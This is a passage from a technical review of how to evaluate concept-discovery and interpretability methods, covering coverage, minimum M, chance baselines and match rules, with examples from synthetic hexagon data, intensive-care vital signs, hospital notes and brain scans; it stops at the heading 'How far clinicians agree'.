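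Human reviewers can take context into account, but this takes considerable effort. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) required decisions on more than 2,000 groups of concepts extracted from aviation safety reports. Software ranked the possible pairs by similarity, but no pair was accepted on similarity alone. Reviewers read the report and considered meaning, intent and polarity (whether a concept is affirmed or denied). Polarity matters more here than in the hexagon. The final step of a bottleneck model can reverse a negated concept, but a report of an engine failure means something very different from a report of no engine failure.

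### When the rule changes the ranking

The choice of threshold can change which method appears better. Suppose one method's best matches for three true concepts score 0.91, 0.91 and 0.50, and a second method's all score 0.89. At a threshold of 0.9, the first method finds two concepts and the second finds none. At 0.85, the second finds all three and the first still finds only two. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reduces this problem by reporting the share of matching features at several thresholds.

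*NoRA* (2026) tests whether AI models can propose reasonable actions for a scene in a video. It compares scores under a rule that takes the best matches and allows repeats with scores under Hungarian assignment, which matches each item at most once. Hungarian assignment lowered every model's score, but by different amounts. Some low-scoring models lost relatively little, which suggests that their proposals were less repetitive. For most models, largely the same videos were easy or hard under both rules.

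Klotz and colleagues found a clearer conflict. They trained autoencoders with between 128 and 4,096 units on representations of bird photographs, and compared the units with attributes that people had marked. Larger autoencoders have more chances to match an attribute by accident, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder. For JumpReLU autoencoders, the adjusted score rose steadily from 256 units to 4,096 when groups of units could match an attribute, but fell slowly as the autoencoder grew when only the best single unit counted. The largest autoencoder therefore looks like the best or one of the worst, depending on the matching rule.

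To test whether the matches were real, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching units switched on or off as expected. The JumpReLU groups responded about equally well at every size, so the rise in their matching score did not reflect better concepts. In TopK autoencoders, matching scores improved up to 2,048 units, but the response to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. The researchers also removed one kind of object at a time from photographs of everyday scenes. Autoencoders with higher group-matching scores responded to these changes no better than others, and those with higher single-unit scores tended to respond worse.

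## Counting recovered concepts and the proposals needed to find them

With a match rule in place, researchers can calculate the coverage of a list of M proposals:

coverage(M) = (correct answers that match at least one of the M proposals) / (all correct answers)

Each answer counts once, however many proposals match it, and proposals that match nothing don't lower the score.

Brown and colleagues measure coverage in three ways on the hexagon data. For single concepts, the correct answers are the 15 lines. For whole explanations, the correct answers are the combinations of lines that classify the points, and the researchers count seven. For completions, they accept one line in advance and count only the explanations that contain it, finding two.

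If only one explanation is correct, coverage can only be 0 or 1. In that case, Brown and colleagues report the minimum M, the smallest M at which the list contains the true explanation.

### The hexagon results

All the hexagon lists contained 20 proposals.

| Selection method | Explanations found, out of 7 | Single concepts found, out of 15 | Completions found, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, absolute distance | 5 | 9 | 2 |
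| Greedy, percent disagreement | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Greedy, Euclidean distance | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Greedy, cosine | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| K-means, Euclidean distance | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| K-means, cosine | 1 | 11 | 2 |

Brown and colleagues write in their abstract that the method finds all possible explanations of the synthetic data, but in their best result it finds six of the supposed seven.

The ranking of the methods reverses between the first two columns. Greedy selection found up to six times as many explanations as K-means, but fewer single concepts. Brown and colleagues suggest that K-means picks proposals that lie between two true concepts. This could explain why it found fewer explanations, but not why it found more single concepts.

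Part of the reason is probably that one score counts whole explanations and the other counts single lines. An explanation counts only if all its lines match and come from the same model, while a single line counts even if the rest of its model is wrong. If each line in a three-line model had an independent 70% chance of matching, all three would match in only 34% of models.

K-means found 11 of the 15 lines, but the six explanations that work with exact 0s and 1s use only nine. At least two of the lines K-means found therefore belong to none of those explanations. An expert who picked one of these lines might be unable to complete a three-line explanation.

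Greedy selection may also have wasted places on negated copies, which its rule favors. Ten lines and their negations would fill all 20 places. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't include the lists.

### How much chance would find

Chance levels are missing from these results, and without them it is hard to say whether six explanations or nine lines is a good score. Chen, Lin and colleagues provide the necessary formula in *HypoSpace* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can list all the explanations that fit a set of observations. If there are K correct explanations, and a single random draw produces explanation i with probability pᵢ, then M draws all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴹ. The average coverage is therefore

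expected coverage = (1/K) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴹ]

If all K are equally likely, this simplifies to 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴹ. The table applies the formula to the hexagon, except for the last row, which assumes 20 different guesses from the 455 possible sets of three lines.

| 20 random draws from | Average number found | Best result of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equally likely explanations | 6.7 | 6 |
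| Six equally likely explanations | 5.8 | 6 |
| 15 equally likely lines | 11.2 | 11 |
| Two equally likely completions | 2.0 | 2 |
| All sets of three lines, seven of them correct | 0.3 | 6 |

The method is clearly better than guessing sets of lines. But most of that advantage could come from the first stage, which samples models and removes the inaccurate ones, and the choice of distance measure may have added little. For single concepts, K-means did about as well as random draws from the 15 lines, and greedy selection did worse. The number of lines in a random list has a standard deviation of about 1.2, so getting nine lines in one run and 11 in another is weak evidence of a real difference.

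The completions test is too easy to be useful for comparing the methods, because twenty random draws would miss one of two equally likely completions only about once in 500,000 attempts.

However, a sampler rarely visits all explanations equally often. If one of the seven explanations makes up 95% of the pool and the other six share the remaining 5%, twenty random draws would find only 1.9 explanations on average. Greedy selection would do much better than random drawing if it found six explanations, but not if it found only one.

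The fairest baseline for the selection stage is therefore 20 random draws from the same filtered pool. This would take almost no extra work, because the pool already exists. Brown and colleagues mention a "naive method" that found one explanation, but don't describe the method.

### When valid proposals repeat themselves

Chen and colleagues call coverage "recovery" and report two other scores with it. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, and uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal. A list of proposals can have perfect validity but poor coverage if it repeats the same few answers.

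In one task, Chen and colleagues gave language models the results of disturbing one part of a system and had them propose diagrams of which parts affect which. For problems with 160 valid diagrams, they collected 160 proposals from each of three models. Every proposal was valid, but GPT-5 found 71% of the valid diagrams, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72% and Grok-4 58%.

Drawing 160 times at random from the valid diagrams, with repeats allowed, would find 63% of them on average. Two of the models did somewhat better than this chance level, and Grok-4 did slightly worse.

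More proposals don't necessarily help. Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals for three models in the hardest version of a task about logical rules. Coverage rose by 1.8 percentage points for one model and fell by 1.4 and 9.9 points for the others. In a separate comparison of seven models on the same kind of task, GPT-5 found 61% of the valid rules with up to three logical operators, but no model found any of the more complex ones. If a method has no chance of proposing some correct answer, its coverage stays below 100% at any M. Overall coverage can hide such a gap, so it helps to report coverage separately for different kinds of answers.

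### What minimum M measures

Minimum M also needs a chance level. Suppose that a pool contains N proposals, K of them correct, and a person reads them in random order. The K correct proposals divide the N − K wrong ones into K + 1 groups, one before the first correct proposal, one after the last, and the others in between. On average, these groups are equally large, so the person reads (N − K)/(K + 1) wrong proposals before the first correct one. Its expected rank is therefore

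(N − K)/(K + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(K + 1)

The chance of at least one correct proposal among the first M is 1 − C(N − K, M)/C(N, M), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Here are the values for a pool of 100.

| Correct proposals in the pool | Expected rank of the first | Chance of one in the first 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 3% |
| 5 | 16.8 | 14% |
| 20 | 4.8 | 49% |
| 50 | 2.0 | 88% |
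| 90 | 1.1 | 99.9% |

A minimum M of 3 is impressive if only one proposal in the pool is correct, but if half are correct, reading proposals in random order would usually do at least as well. Brown and colleagues report values from 1 to 3 on patient data but don't report what share of the proposals were correct.

A greedy list starts with a random proposal, so a minimum M of 1 is not evidence about the distance measure. Repeating the selection with different starting proposals would show how often the first one is correct.

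If the starting proposal stays the same, each longer greedy list contains the shorter one, so a true explanation in the list of three is also in the list of four. K-means forms new groups for every M, so a correct proposal can drop out when the list gets longer.

For example, suppose five proposals differ only in the position of a threshold, with values of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and only 5 is correct. With M = 1, the mean is 5 and K-means returns the correct proposal. With M = 2, it groups the 5 with either the two 0s or the two 10s, and returns 0 and 10. With M = 3, it returns 0, 5 and 10. The minimum M is 1, but a person who asked for two proposals would not see the correct one.

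K-means also makes minimum M harder to interpret as a measure of reading effort. With a minimum M of 3, a person who asks for one proposal, then two, then three may have to read six in total. If they ask for three from the start, the first one they read may be correct, because the groups have no natural order.

Minimum M also ignores every proposal after the first correct one. If several explanations are correct, a list whose only correct proposal is in second place gets the same score as a list with a different correct explanation in every place from the second onward, so minimum M is a poor measure for the hexagon.

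Even if there is only one true explanation, using minimum M assumes that the reader will recognize it. A doctor might accept a plausible but wrong explanation ranked first and never reach the true one ranked third.

Some runs may never find the true explanation, and leaving them out can reverse a comparison. Suppose method A finds it on the second proposal in half of its runs and never finds it in the others, while method B always finds it on the fourth. If the researchers average only the successful runs, A looks better, with an average of 2 proposals against 4 for B. A fairer comparison would give the share of all runs that succeeded within the first M proposals. At M = 2 that is 50% for A and 0% for B, and at M = 4 it is 50% for A and 100% for B.

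### The same problem in search engines

Search engine researchers have evaluated similar lists for decades. *Beyond Independent Relevance* (Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty, 2003) gives the example of a person searching for uses of robots, who wants results that cover many different uses. Ten articles about welding robots would be little better than one. Human assessors identified 35 uses, or "subtopics", for this topic and recorded which documents covered each one.

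Zhai and colleagues define subtopic recall at rank k as the share of subtopics that the first k documents cover. This is the same as coverage, with documents as proposals and subtopics as true concepts. They also define minRank(r), the smallest rank at which a list reaches a subtopic recall of r. If there is only one true explanation, minRank(1) is the minimum M. If there are several, minRank also gives the number of proposals needed to find half or all of them.

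A good minRank depends on how many proposals even a perfect list would need. Zhai and colleagues therefore divide the best possible minRank by the method's own, and call the result subtopic precision:

subtopic precision at r = minRank(r) of the best possible list / minRank(r) of the method's list

Three explanations are enough to cover all nine lines that appear in the hexagon's six explanations: one with the lines that cut off clusters 1, 3 and 5, one with the lines that cut off clusters 2, 4 and 6, and one with the three lines that halve the hexagon. A method that needs six proposals to cover them all has a subtopic precision of 3/6, or 0.5.

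Longer proposals also take more effort to read. Zhai and colleagues suggest counting a fixed amount of effort for each document plus a fixed amount for each subtopic in it, and set both to 1 in their experiments. If we count every proposed line as a subtopic, 20 single lines take 40 units of effort and 20 three-line explanations take 80. The two hexagon tests therefore require different amounts of reading, even though M is 20 in both.

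A list that covers every concept may have to repeat some of them, as Carterette and Chandar point out in *Probabilistic Models of Ranking Novel Documents for Faceted Topic Retrieval* (2009). In one of their examples, the smallest set of documents that covers all 14 subtopics repeats four of them. They therefore report redundancy separately from recall and precision. In the hexagon, a complete list of the six explanations contains each of the nine lines twice, so a penalty for repeated lines would lower the score of a perfect answer.

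### The number of concepts in one explanation

Minimum M is easy to confuse with the number of concepts that a single explanation needs. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff measure that number in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023). They look for concepts in an image classifier's last layer of activations. Each concept is a group of directions, so it can have more than one dimension.

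The classifier computes its score for a class, such as "zebra", by multiplying the activations by a list of weights, w. The part of w that lies outside all the concepts is w⊥. Vielhaben and colleagues define completeness as

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Completeness is 1 if the concepts include every direction that the class score uses, and 0 if they include none. The researchers counted how many concepts each method needed to reach a completeness of 0.5, and averaged the counts over ten classes.

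| Method | Concepts needed | Average dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering, the recommended method | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| K-means | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 |

These concepts are parts of one explanation, whereas M is the number of alternatives a person chooses from. The calculation also doesn't use known concepts, so a low number isn't evidence that the concepts are correct.

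The count also depends heavily on how broad the concepts are. Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 210 dimensions for sparse subspace clustering, 200 for K-means and 147 for PCA, so PCA needs the most concepts but the fewest dimensions. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that a method could win trivially by putting everything into one concept, so they also compare the concepts' sizes and how much they differ from one another.

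### Counting how often a concept appears

Coverage gives full credit to a true concept that appears only once in the list. Feng, Kothari and colleagues instead measure how often true concepts appear in the sets of questions that BC-LLM, their language-model method, returns. If each set contains K learned concepts and there are K* true ones, the measures are:

concept precision = (1/K) × Σₖ P(learned concept k matches a true concept)

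concept recall = (1/K*) × Σⱼ P(true concept j matches one of the learned concepts)

Each probability is the share of the saved sets in which the statement is true. The published formulas for precision and recall both divide by K. But the experiment with known concepts had five true concepts and six learned ones, so dividing by six would limit recall to 0.83 even if every set contained all five true concepts.

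Suppose BC-LLM saves 20 sets of six questions. Smoking appears in all 20 sets, alcohol in 15, drug use in 10, unemployment in 5 and retirement in none. Concept recall is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/5 = 0.5. If no set contains the same true concept twice, 50 of the 120 questions are correct, and concept precision is 0.42. Coverage over all 20 sets is 0.8, because four of the five concepts appear at least once.

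Duplicates can raise precision without raising recall. If a second question about smoking replaced a wrong question in every set, precision would rise to 70/120, or 0.58, while recall would stay at 0.5. This is a realistic concern because Feng, Kothari and colleagues found that BC-LLM returned many versions of the smoking question that were nearly indistinguishable on the data.

Concept recall is most useful when only one explanation is correct. If a sampler found all six of the hexagon's explanations and correctly returned them equally often, each of the nine lines would appear in a third of the samples. Concept recall would then be only 0.33, whether the researchers counted all nine lines as true or only the three in one explanation.

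### What to report

A test should show coverage at every M up to the limit, since a method can look better just because its list is longer. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) demonstrates this with OpenHypBench, a benchmark of 15 artificial datasets with 351 planted hypotheses. A typical hypothesis might be that customers whose last purchase was more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. The methods receive only a large table and an outcome, and must find which of more than 50 variables matter and how.

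HypAgent found 51% of the planted hypotheses, the most of any method. The runner-up, which gave a language model the variables that a separate prediction model had ranked as important, found 40%. To compare the methods at equal numbers of proposals, the researchers randomly sampled between one and 25 proposals per dataset from each method's list. HypAgent led at every sample size, but the runner-up's recall was similar to that of other language-model methods, which suggests that much of its recall on the full lists came from making more proposals.

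Random samples are a fair way to compare unordered lists. It is better to keep a greedy list in its original order, because the order is part of the method's output. K-means needs a new run for each M.

Wrong proposals also matter, because someone has to read them. Brown and colleagues report six explanations in a list of 20, but not whether the other 14 proposals were wrong or repeated the same six. To calculate precision, OpenHypBench removes duplicates and tests each remaining proposal by changing the relevant variables in the program that generated the data. A proposal that passes counts as correct even if nobody planted it. HypAgent's precision was 0.47, so about half of its distinct proposals failed.

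Recording how close a method came to the answers it missed is also useful. For 119 of the 172 planted hypotheses it missed, HypAgent identified a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong. A concept test could similarly report the highest F1 score that any proposal reached against each missing concept. A score of 0.88 might mean that a threshold is slightly off, while a score near chance would mean that the method never found the concept at all.

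Researchers should repeat the whole test, including the sampling. If they only repeat the selection from one pool, the results will look too stable, because an explanation that is missing from the pool will be missing every time. With several datasets, the uncertainty estimate also has to account for the correlation between answers from the same dataset. *Searching for What Matters* does this by resampling entire datasets 2,000 times instead of treating the 351 hypotheses as independent. Brown and colleagues give one number per method and no measure of spread, so the difference between five and six explanations could easily be due to chance.

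## Patient data with an outcome rule set by the researchers

Brown and colleagues also tested their method on measurements from hospital patients, using labels that they computed with their own rule. In such semi-synthetic data, the inputs are real but researchers define the concepts or the outcome, so the correct answer is known.

The test is harder with real patient data than with synthetic images of independent shapes, because several vital signs tend to be abnormal together and some are abnormal much less often than others.

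### Five vital signs from intensive care

This test repeats the hospital alarm task with real readings from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The data cover the same five vital signs at 2,252 time points. Brown and colleagues chose a danger threshold for each sign, and the label is again 1 when at least two signs have crossed their thresholds.

They count only the set of five thresholds as a correct explanation, so they report the minimum M, the number of proposals needed to reach it. They also look for single concepts in lists of 20, first without giving the method any help and then after giving it the breathing-rate concept.

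| Selection method | Minimum M | Single concepts found, out of 5 | Other concepts found with breathing rate given, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, absolute distance | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Greedy, percent disagreement | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Greedy, Euclidean distance | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Greedy, cosine | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| K-means, Euclidean distance | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| K-means, cosine | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Blood pressure was missing from every list of single concepts, with or without help.

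The low values of minimum M are weak evidence that any of the methods selects proposals well, because a large part of the pool probably counted as correct. In three of the four greedy lists, the random starting model was already correct. If only one model in ten were correct and each list had its own random start, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

Without help, every method found three of the four concepts other than breathing rate, but when given breathing rate as a correct concept to start from, none found more than two. Brown and colleagues call this kind of guidance effective and don't comment on the drop. It may just be bad luck in the second round of sampling. If all six methods chose from the same pool, a poor pool would lower all six numbers.

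### The missing blood pressure concept

The results also seem to contradict each other, which the paper doesn't explain. Blood pressure never appears in a list of 20 single concepts, even though a list of one to three models contains the whole explanation.

The selection step could have missed blood pressure by chance, but that is unlikely if many models in the pool contained it. If three-quarters of the models had a blood pressure concept among their five, it would make up 15% of the single concepts in the pool, and 20 random draws would miss it only 4% of the time.

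The match rule is a more likely cause. It requires each concept in a proposed model to match a different true concept, but as written, it doesn't require every true concept to have a match. Brown and colleagues don't report how many concepts their patient models had. If they had four or fewer, a model could count as the true explanation without including blood pressure.

Negation may also be responsible, since it counts as a match for whole models but perhaps not for single concepts. If blood pressure crossed its threshold in at most 2/11 of cases, a concept that is always 1 would match the negation of blood pressure. A model with this constant in fifth place could then pass, although the constant would not count as blood pressure in a list of single concepts.

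Such a model could easily pass the accuracy filter, because blood pressure changes the label only when exactly one other vital sign is abnormal. Suppose that blood pressure is abnormal 5% of the time and each of the other four signs 20% of the time, all independently. Exactly one of the four is then abnormal at 41% of time points, so a model that ignores blood pressure mislabels only 0.05 × 0.41, or about 2%, of time points. Learning the concept would improve accuracy so little that the sampler might never learn it.

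A single logistic regression may have been unable to learn the blood pressure concept. The paper describes the concepts as measurements "above or below" undesirable thresholds. If both very low and very high pressure counted as abnormal, the model could not reproduce the concept, because its output can only rise or only fall as pressure increases.

Most of these possibilities would be easy to check if the paper reported the number of concepts per model and how often each sign was abnormal. The frequency of alarms also matters. If each of the five signs were independently abnormal 10% of the time, a model that never raised an alarm would be right 92% of the time and would pass a 90% accuracy threshold.

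It is also unclear how many patients the 2,252 time points come from. Readings taken from one patient an hour apart can be almost identical, so the data may contain far fewer than 2,252 independent cases. As with the hexagon, there is no measure of how much the results would vary between runs.

### One rule, several explanations

Brown and colleagues treat the five thresholds as the only correct explanation because those thresholds define the label. But when vital signs are correlated, a different set of concepts may predict the label almost as well.

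Suppose that low oxygen and very fast breathing are each present at 10% of time points, and both at 6%. Very fast breathing then has an F1 score of 0.6 as a substitute for low oxygen, far below the 0.9 needed for a match. The two concepts differ at 8% of time points, but replacing one with the other changes the label only where exactly one of the other four signs is abnormal. If that is the case at 40% of the time points where they differ, the substitute still gives the right label at 97% of all time points.

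Each concept is a weighted sum of all five measurements, so instead of using a threshold on one measurement, a model can blend heart rate with breathing rate if the blend predicts alarms well. More flexible models have even more alternatives. *Many Ways to be Right* (2025) presents a method for training neural networks that are all accurate but rely on different concepts.

A valid alternative counts as a success in the hexagon test but as a failure in the patient test, even if the labels give no reason to prefer the official answer. A simple check would be to retrain the models without the blood pressure readings. If they predicted alarms equally well, the labels could not show whether a model needs blood pressure.

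### Removing the correlations first

In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) ran a check of this kind on heat maps, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered to a prediction. They used about 45,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health database. A network trained to predict the volume of the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, might estimate it from the size of the ventricles, which are fluid-filled spaces elsewhere in the brain. If a heat map then marked the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the map was wrong or the network had used them.

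The researchers left the scans unchanged and altered what the networks had to predict:

1. They took a measure of one brain region and a large set of related measures from other regions.
2. They used PCA to find the main patterns in which the other measures vary together, for example because of head size, age or the scanner.
3. They subtracted the part of the target measure that these patterns could predict, which left a value specific to the region.
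4. They trained a network to predict this value from the whole scan, then checked whether prediction failed when they blanked out the region.

With the region blanked out, a network could predict almost none of the variation in the outcome. A heat map that marks other regions therefore misrepresents the network as well as the outcome rule.

Siegel and colleagues also combined the corrected measures into "artificial diseases". A person has the disease if one measure is in the top 40% and another is in the bottom 40%. The researchers excluded people with values in between. If the two measures are independent and everyone in the middle fifth of either is excluded, a quarter of the remaining people have the disease, which fits the reported ratio of about one patient to three controls. A network could then be right 75% of the time by calling everyone healthy. The trained networks reached 80% to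 83%, a modest gain over that baseline if these figures are plain accuracy.

Two of the most widely used methods, GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), did badly. GradCAM builds its map from a late layer of the network, and it often missed the right region. LRP traces a prediction back through the layers, and it marked many unrelated regions. SmoothGrad was reliably accurate. It adds random noise to the scan several times and averages how strongly the prediction responds to each point.

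On a standard set of photographs the ranking reversed, with LRP and GradCAM ahead of SmoothGrad. This is good evidence that researchers should test a method on the kind of data it will be used for. However, the tests differed in more than the subject of the images, since most brain tasks involved predicting a number from a three-dimensional scan, while the photographs were flat images to be classified. Siegel and colleagues suggest that some LRP rules suit classification better than predicting numbers.

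Correcting the measures also made them harder to interpret. A doctor knows what a small hippocampus can mean, but may not know what it means for a hippocampus to be smaller than predicted from other brain measures. The researchers acknowledge that the clinical meaning of the corrected measures needs further study.

### Social factors in hospital notes

Feng, Kothari and colleagues set an outcome rule for text instead of measurements. They used about 7,000 real notes from MIMIC-IV, another hospital database, and made the label depend on five social factors: whether the note mentions past or present drinking, smoking or recreational drug use, and whether it implies that the patient is unemployed or retired. The rule is

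score = 4 × alcohol − 4 × smoking + 5 × drugs + 4 × unemployed + 4 × retired

and the probability that the label is 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

| Patient | Score | Probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five factors | 0 | 50% |
| Drinks | 4 | 98% |
| Smokes | −4 | 2% |
| Drinks and smokes | 0 | 50% |
| Uses drugs and smokes | 1 | 73% |
| Retired, drinks and smokes | 4 | 98% |

The rule makes no medical sense, since smoking cancels out the effect of drinking. This is useful for the test because a language model can't infer the answer from health information in its training data. The researchers also didn't give the model the label's meaning.

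The cancellation makes the concepts harder to find one at a time. If four in five drinkers also smoke and have none of the other factors, the label is 1 for only about 60% of drinkers, even though drinking alone raises the probability to 98%. BC-LLM chooses each question based on the others, so it has a better chance of finding both smoking and drinking.

Feng, Kothari and colleagues trained models with six questions on 100, 200, 400 or 800 notes and tested them on 500 others. They repeated this with four random samples of notes. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the labels as well as a model that had been given the five true concepts. It also recovered the true concepts better than two other methods that use language models. One summarizes the most predictive phrases into concepts in a single pass. The other adds concepts by examining a few misclassified cases at a time, and can't revise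 a concept after adding it.

The questions BC-LLM returned were more concentrated on the true concepts with 800 notes than with 100. But the researchers point out that a single concept, such as smoking status, can be refined endlessly. In real notes, "smokes", "used to smoke" and "has a history of smoking" describe overlapping groups of patients. A program that draws hexagons and stars produces such overlapping concepts only if someone builds them in.

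The match rule is loose enough to allow these differences. A learned question counts as a match if its answers have an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the answers to a true question, and the researchers then confirmed by hand that every matching pair was closely related. Suppose half of the patients have ever smoked, and half of those still do. "Currently smokes" then has a correlation of 0.58 with the true concept, "has ever smoked", and counts as a match, although its F1 score is only 0.67. Feng, Kothari and colleagues deliberately accept such overlaps, but a doctor may care a great deal whether a patient has quit.

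The search was also narrow because the researchers used only the "Chief Complaint" and "Social History" sections of the hospital notes. Doctors record smoking, drinking, drug use and work in the social history. Full discharge notes, with pages of diagnoses and medications, would contain many more wrong concepts to choose from. One of the researchers' example prompts for summarizing notes also lists social determinants of health among the things to look for. If they used a similar prompt in this experiment, the language model had a useful hint.

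### Findings inserted into scans

Researchers can also add a known finding to a real image. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (*Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, 2023) started with brain scans of about 1,000 healthy young adults. They added three to five bright spots to each slice, similar to the white spots that often appear in aging brains. The spots in a slice were either all round or all irregular, and their shape determined the class.

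To measure roundness, the researchers compared a spot's area to that of a circle with the same perimeter. Round spots score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. A square scores 0.79, and a rectangle six times as long as it is wide scores 0.38.

The researchers knew the exact position of every spot, so they could score heat maps by pixel. If the spots cover 300 pixels, for example, the score is the share of the map's 300 strongest pixels that lie inside them. The researchers tested several methods on networks that had first learned to classify either photographs or brain scans. Scores varied widely for every method, even on the 2,371 test images that every network classified correctly, with individual maps ranging from very good to very poor.

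However, every slice contains spots, and only their shape distinguishes the classes, so a map can score well by marking the right pixels without showing that the shape mattered. A network may also use the tissue around a spot to estimate how bright the spot would be without the background, which helps it classify the image even though the tissue is unrelated to the class. Oliveira and colleagues count marking this tissue as an error, so a map may score poorly even if it describes the network correctly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same set of images as a benchmark.

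Adding a finding to an image can leave traces that are easier to detect than the finding itself. In *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) needed images of the retina with and without a given lesion, to find the direction in a network's activations that represents it. For the positive examples, they cut lesions out of real images and pasted them onto healthy retinas. For the negative examples, they pasted patches of healthy tissue in the same way, so that both sets would contain pasted edges but only the positive set would contain the lesion.

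Pasting also separates findings that usually occur together. In ordinary patient images, a lesion often appears alongside other abnormalities, so a direction learned from these images may represent the mixture. Pasting more patches strengthens the signal but makes the image look more artificial.

Newer methods use image generators instead of cutting and pasting. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) describes models that insert lesion-like tissue into healthy brain scans. In one version, a final blending step keeps every pixel outside the chosen area identical to the original. This confines the difference to a known area, but a network could still detect a texture typical of the generator rather than the lesion itself.

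A generator may also fail to draw what the researchers asked for, so a requested concept can't be assumed to be present in the image. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models*, add findings to real chest x-rays or delete them, mainly to create more varied training data. An earlier method generated each new image from an altered report alone, and the result could show a different chest. The new method edits the original x-ray, so the ribs and lungs mostly stay the same. To check whether each finding had appeared or disappeared as intended, the researchers used another model to describe each image and compared the description with the intended findings. Two radiologists also reviewed 100 of the images. They judged these more plausible than images from the earlier method, but their readings did not always match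 the intended findings. The researchers attribute most of these disagreements to the kind of ambiguity found in real diagnosis.

None of these studies tests whether a method can discover which of several inserted findings determine a label. Researchers could test this on real scans by inserting findings and setting the label with a rule like the one Lucieri and colleagues used for their drawn lesions.

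### Health records with other known answers

*Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) tests whether a method can estimate treatment effects, using two datasets in which the researchers know the true effect. For SynSum, a language model wrote notes for 10,000 invented patients from a list of symptoms such as fever and cough. MIMIC-Syn starts from real MIMIC-III records. In both datasets, the text contains information that affects the treatment as well as the outcome. Datasets like these could also support a recovery test, since the symptoms behind each SynSum note are known, but the paper uses them to measure errors in estimated treatment effects.

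*Information Set Emulation* (2026) tests whether a method can recover details of 600 candidate features from 120 fully synthetic patients, such as each feature's source, when it was recorded and its causal role. The researchers also set the probability of each kind of extraction error in advance, so the test illustrates how errors would pass through the procedure but gives no evidence of how often a real system would make them.

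### What an imposed rule leaves out

When researchers set the outcome rule, the right concepts are enough to predict the label, apart from any randomness the researchers add, but they may not be enough to predict real outcomes. Feng, Kothari and colleagues applied BC-LLM to real readmissions of heart failure patients. Adding four concepts from the patients' notes to a hospital's existing model raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.64. Four clinicians, one of whom co-wrote the paper, found the new model easier to understand. Nobody could calculate how many of the true concepts it had found, because nobody knows all the reasons these patients return to the hospital.

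Real outcomes also depend on treatment. In the alarm task, a fever counts toward the label whatever the doctors do about it. If the label were death in the hospital, it would reflect the effect of any antibiotics doctors gave for the fever. A model could then learn to associate a dangerous sign with fairly low risk because doctors usually treat it in time.

Researchers who set the outcome rule can also remove misleading patterns found in real data. Siegel and colleagues did this, and they warn that networks trained on real diagnoses may rely on differences between scanners or groups of patients. An accurate heat map would then show what the network had learned but could mislead a doctor about the disease.

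Some imposed rules also have little to do with any medical question. Oliveira and colleagues admit that their distinction between round and irregular spots has no direct physiological basis. They would have preferred to compare healthy brains with damaged ones, but could not say which pixels a correct explanation should mark in a healthy brain.

The researchers nevertheless defend using imposed rules instead of expert labels. Experts can miss a real pattern that a network has found, which makes a correct explanation look wrong, or they can label a feature unrelated to the disease. Medical opinion also changes, and the researchers cite the proteins long thought to cause dementia, whose role is now disputed. They still regard tests on expert-labeled patient data as a valuable next step.

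## Patient data with concepts labelled by clinicians

Researchers can't calculate coverage or the minimum M for real patient outcomes, but they can measure how well the proposed concepts predict the outcome for new patients and how closely each one agrees with clinicians' labels. They can also ask clinicians whether the concepts seem relevant.

### The main datasets and their faults

Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed the datasets in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. Bird photographs appear in 72 of the papers, while SkinCon, the most popular medical dataset, appears in 15. The table shows four of the medical datasets and the problems Skirzyński and colleagues found in their concept labels.

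| Dataset | Task | Images | Concepts | Problems with the concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | Noisy, subjective |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma or not | 2,022 | 7 | Subjective |
| PH2 | Melanoma or not | 200 | 7 | Subjective |
| CheXpert | Abnormalities in chest x-rays | 224,316 | 14 | Noisy, missing, subjective |

"Noisy" means that annotators made errors or were uncertain, and "missing" means that the dataset lacks some values. CheXpert has missing values because a program extracted its labels from radiologists' reports, and radiologists don't mention every finding. Suppose a finding is present in 20% of x-rays, radiologists mention it in three-quarters of those cases, and researchers treat "not mentioned" as "absent". A perfect detector would then have a precision of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.86, both below a match threshold of 0.9.

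PH2 has a different problem, which is that it contains only 200 images. A concept present in a tenth of them has 20 positive examples, so missing one lowers recall by five percentage points.

These datasets were not designed for training bottleneck models, and it is unclear which of their concepts matter to the task or whether the concept lists are complete. A method may therefore do badly because of its own flaws or because of the data.

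### How far clinicians agree

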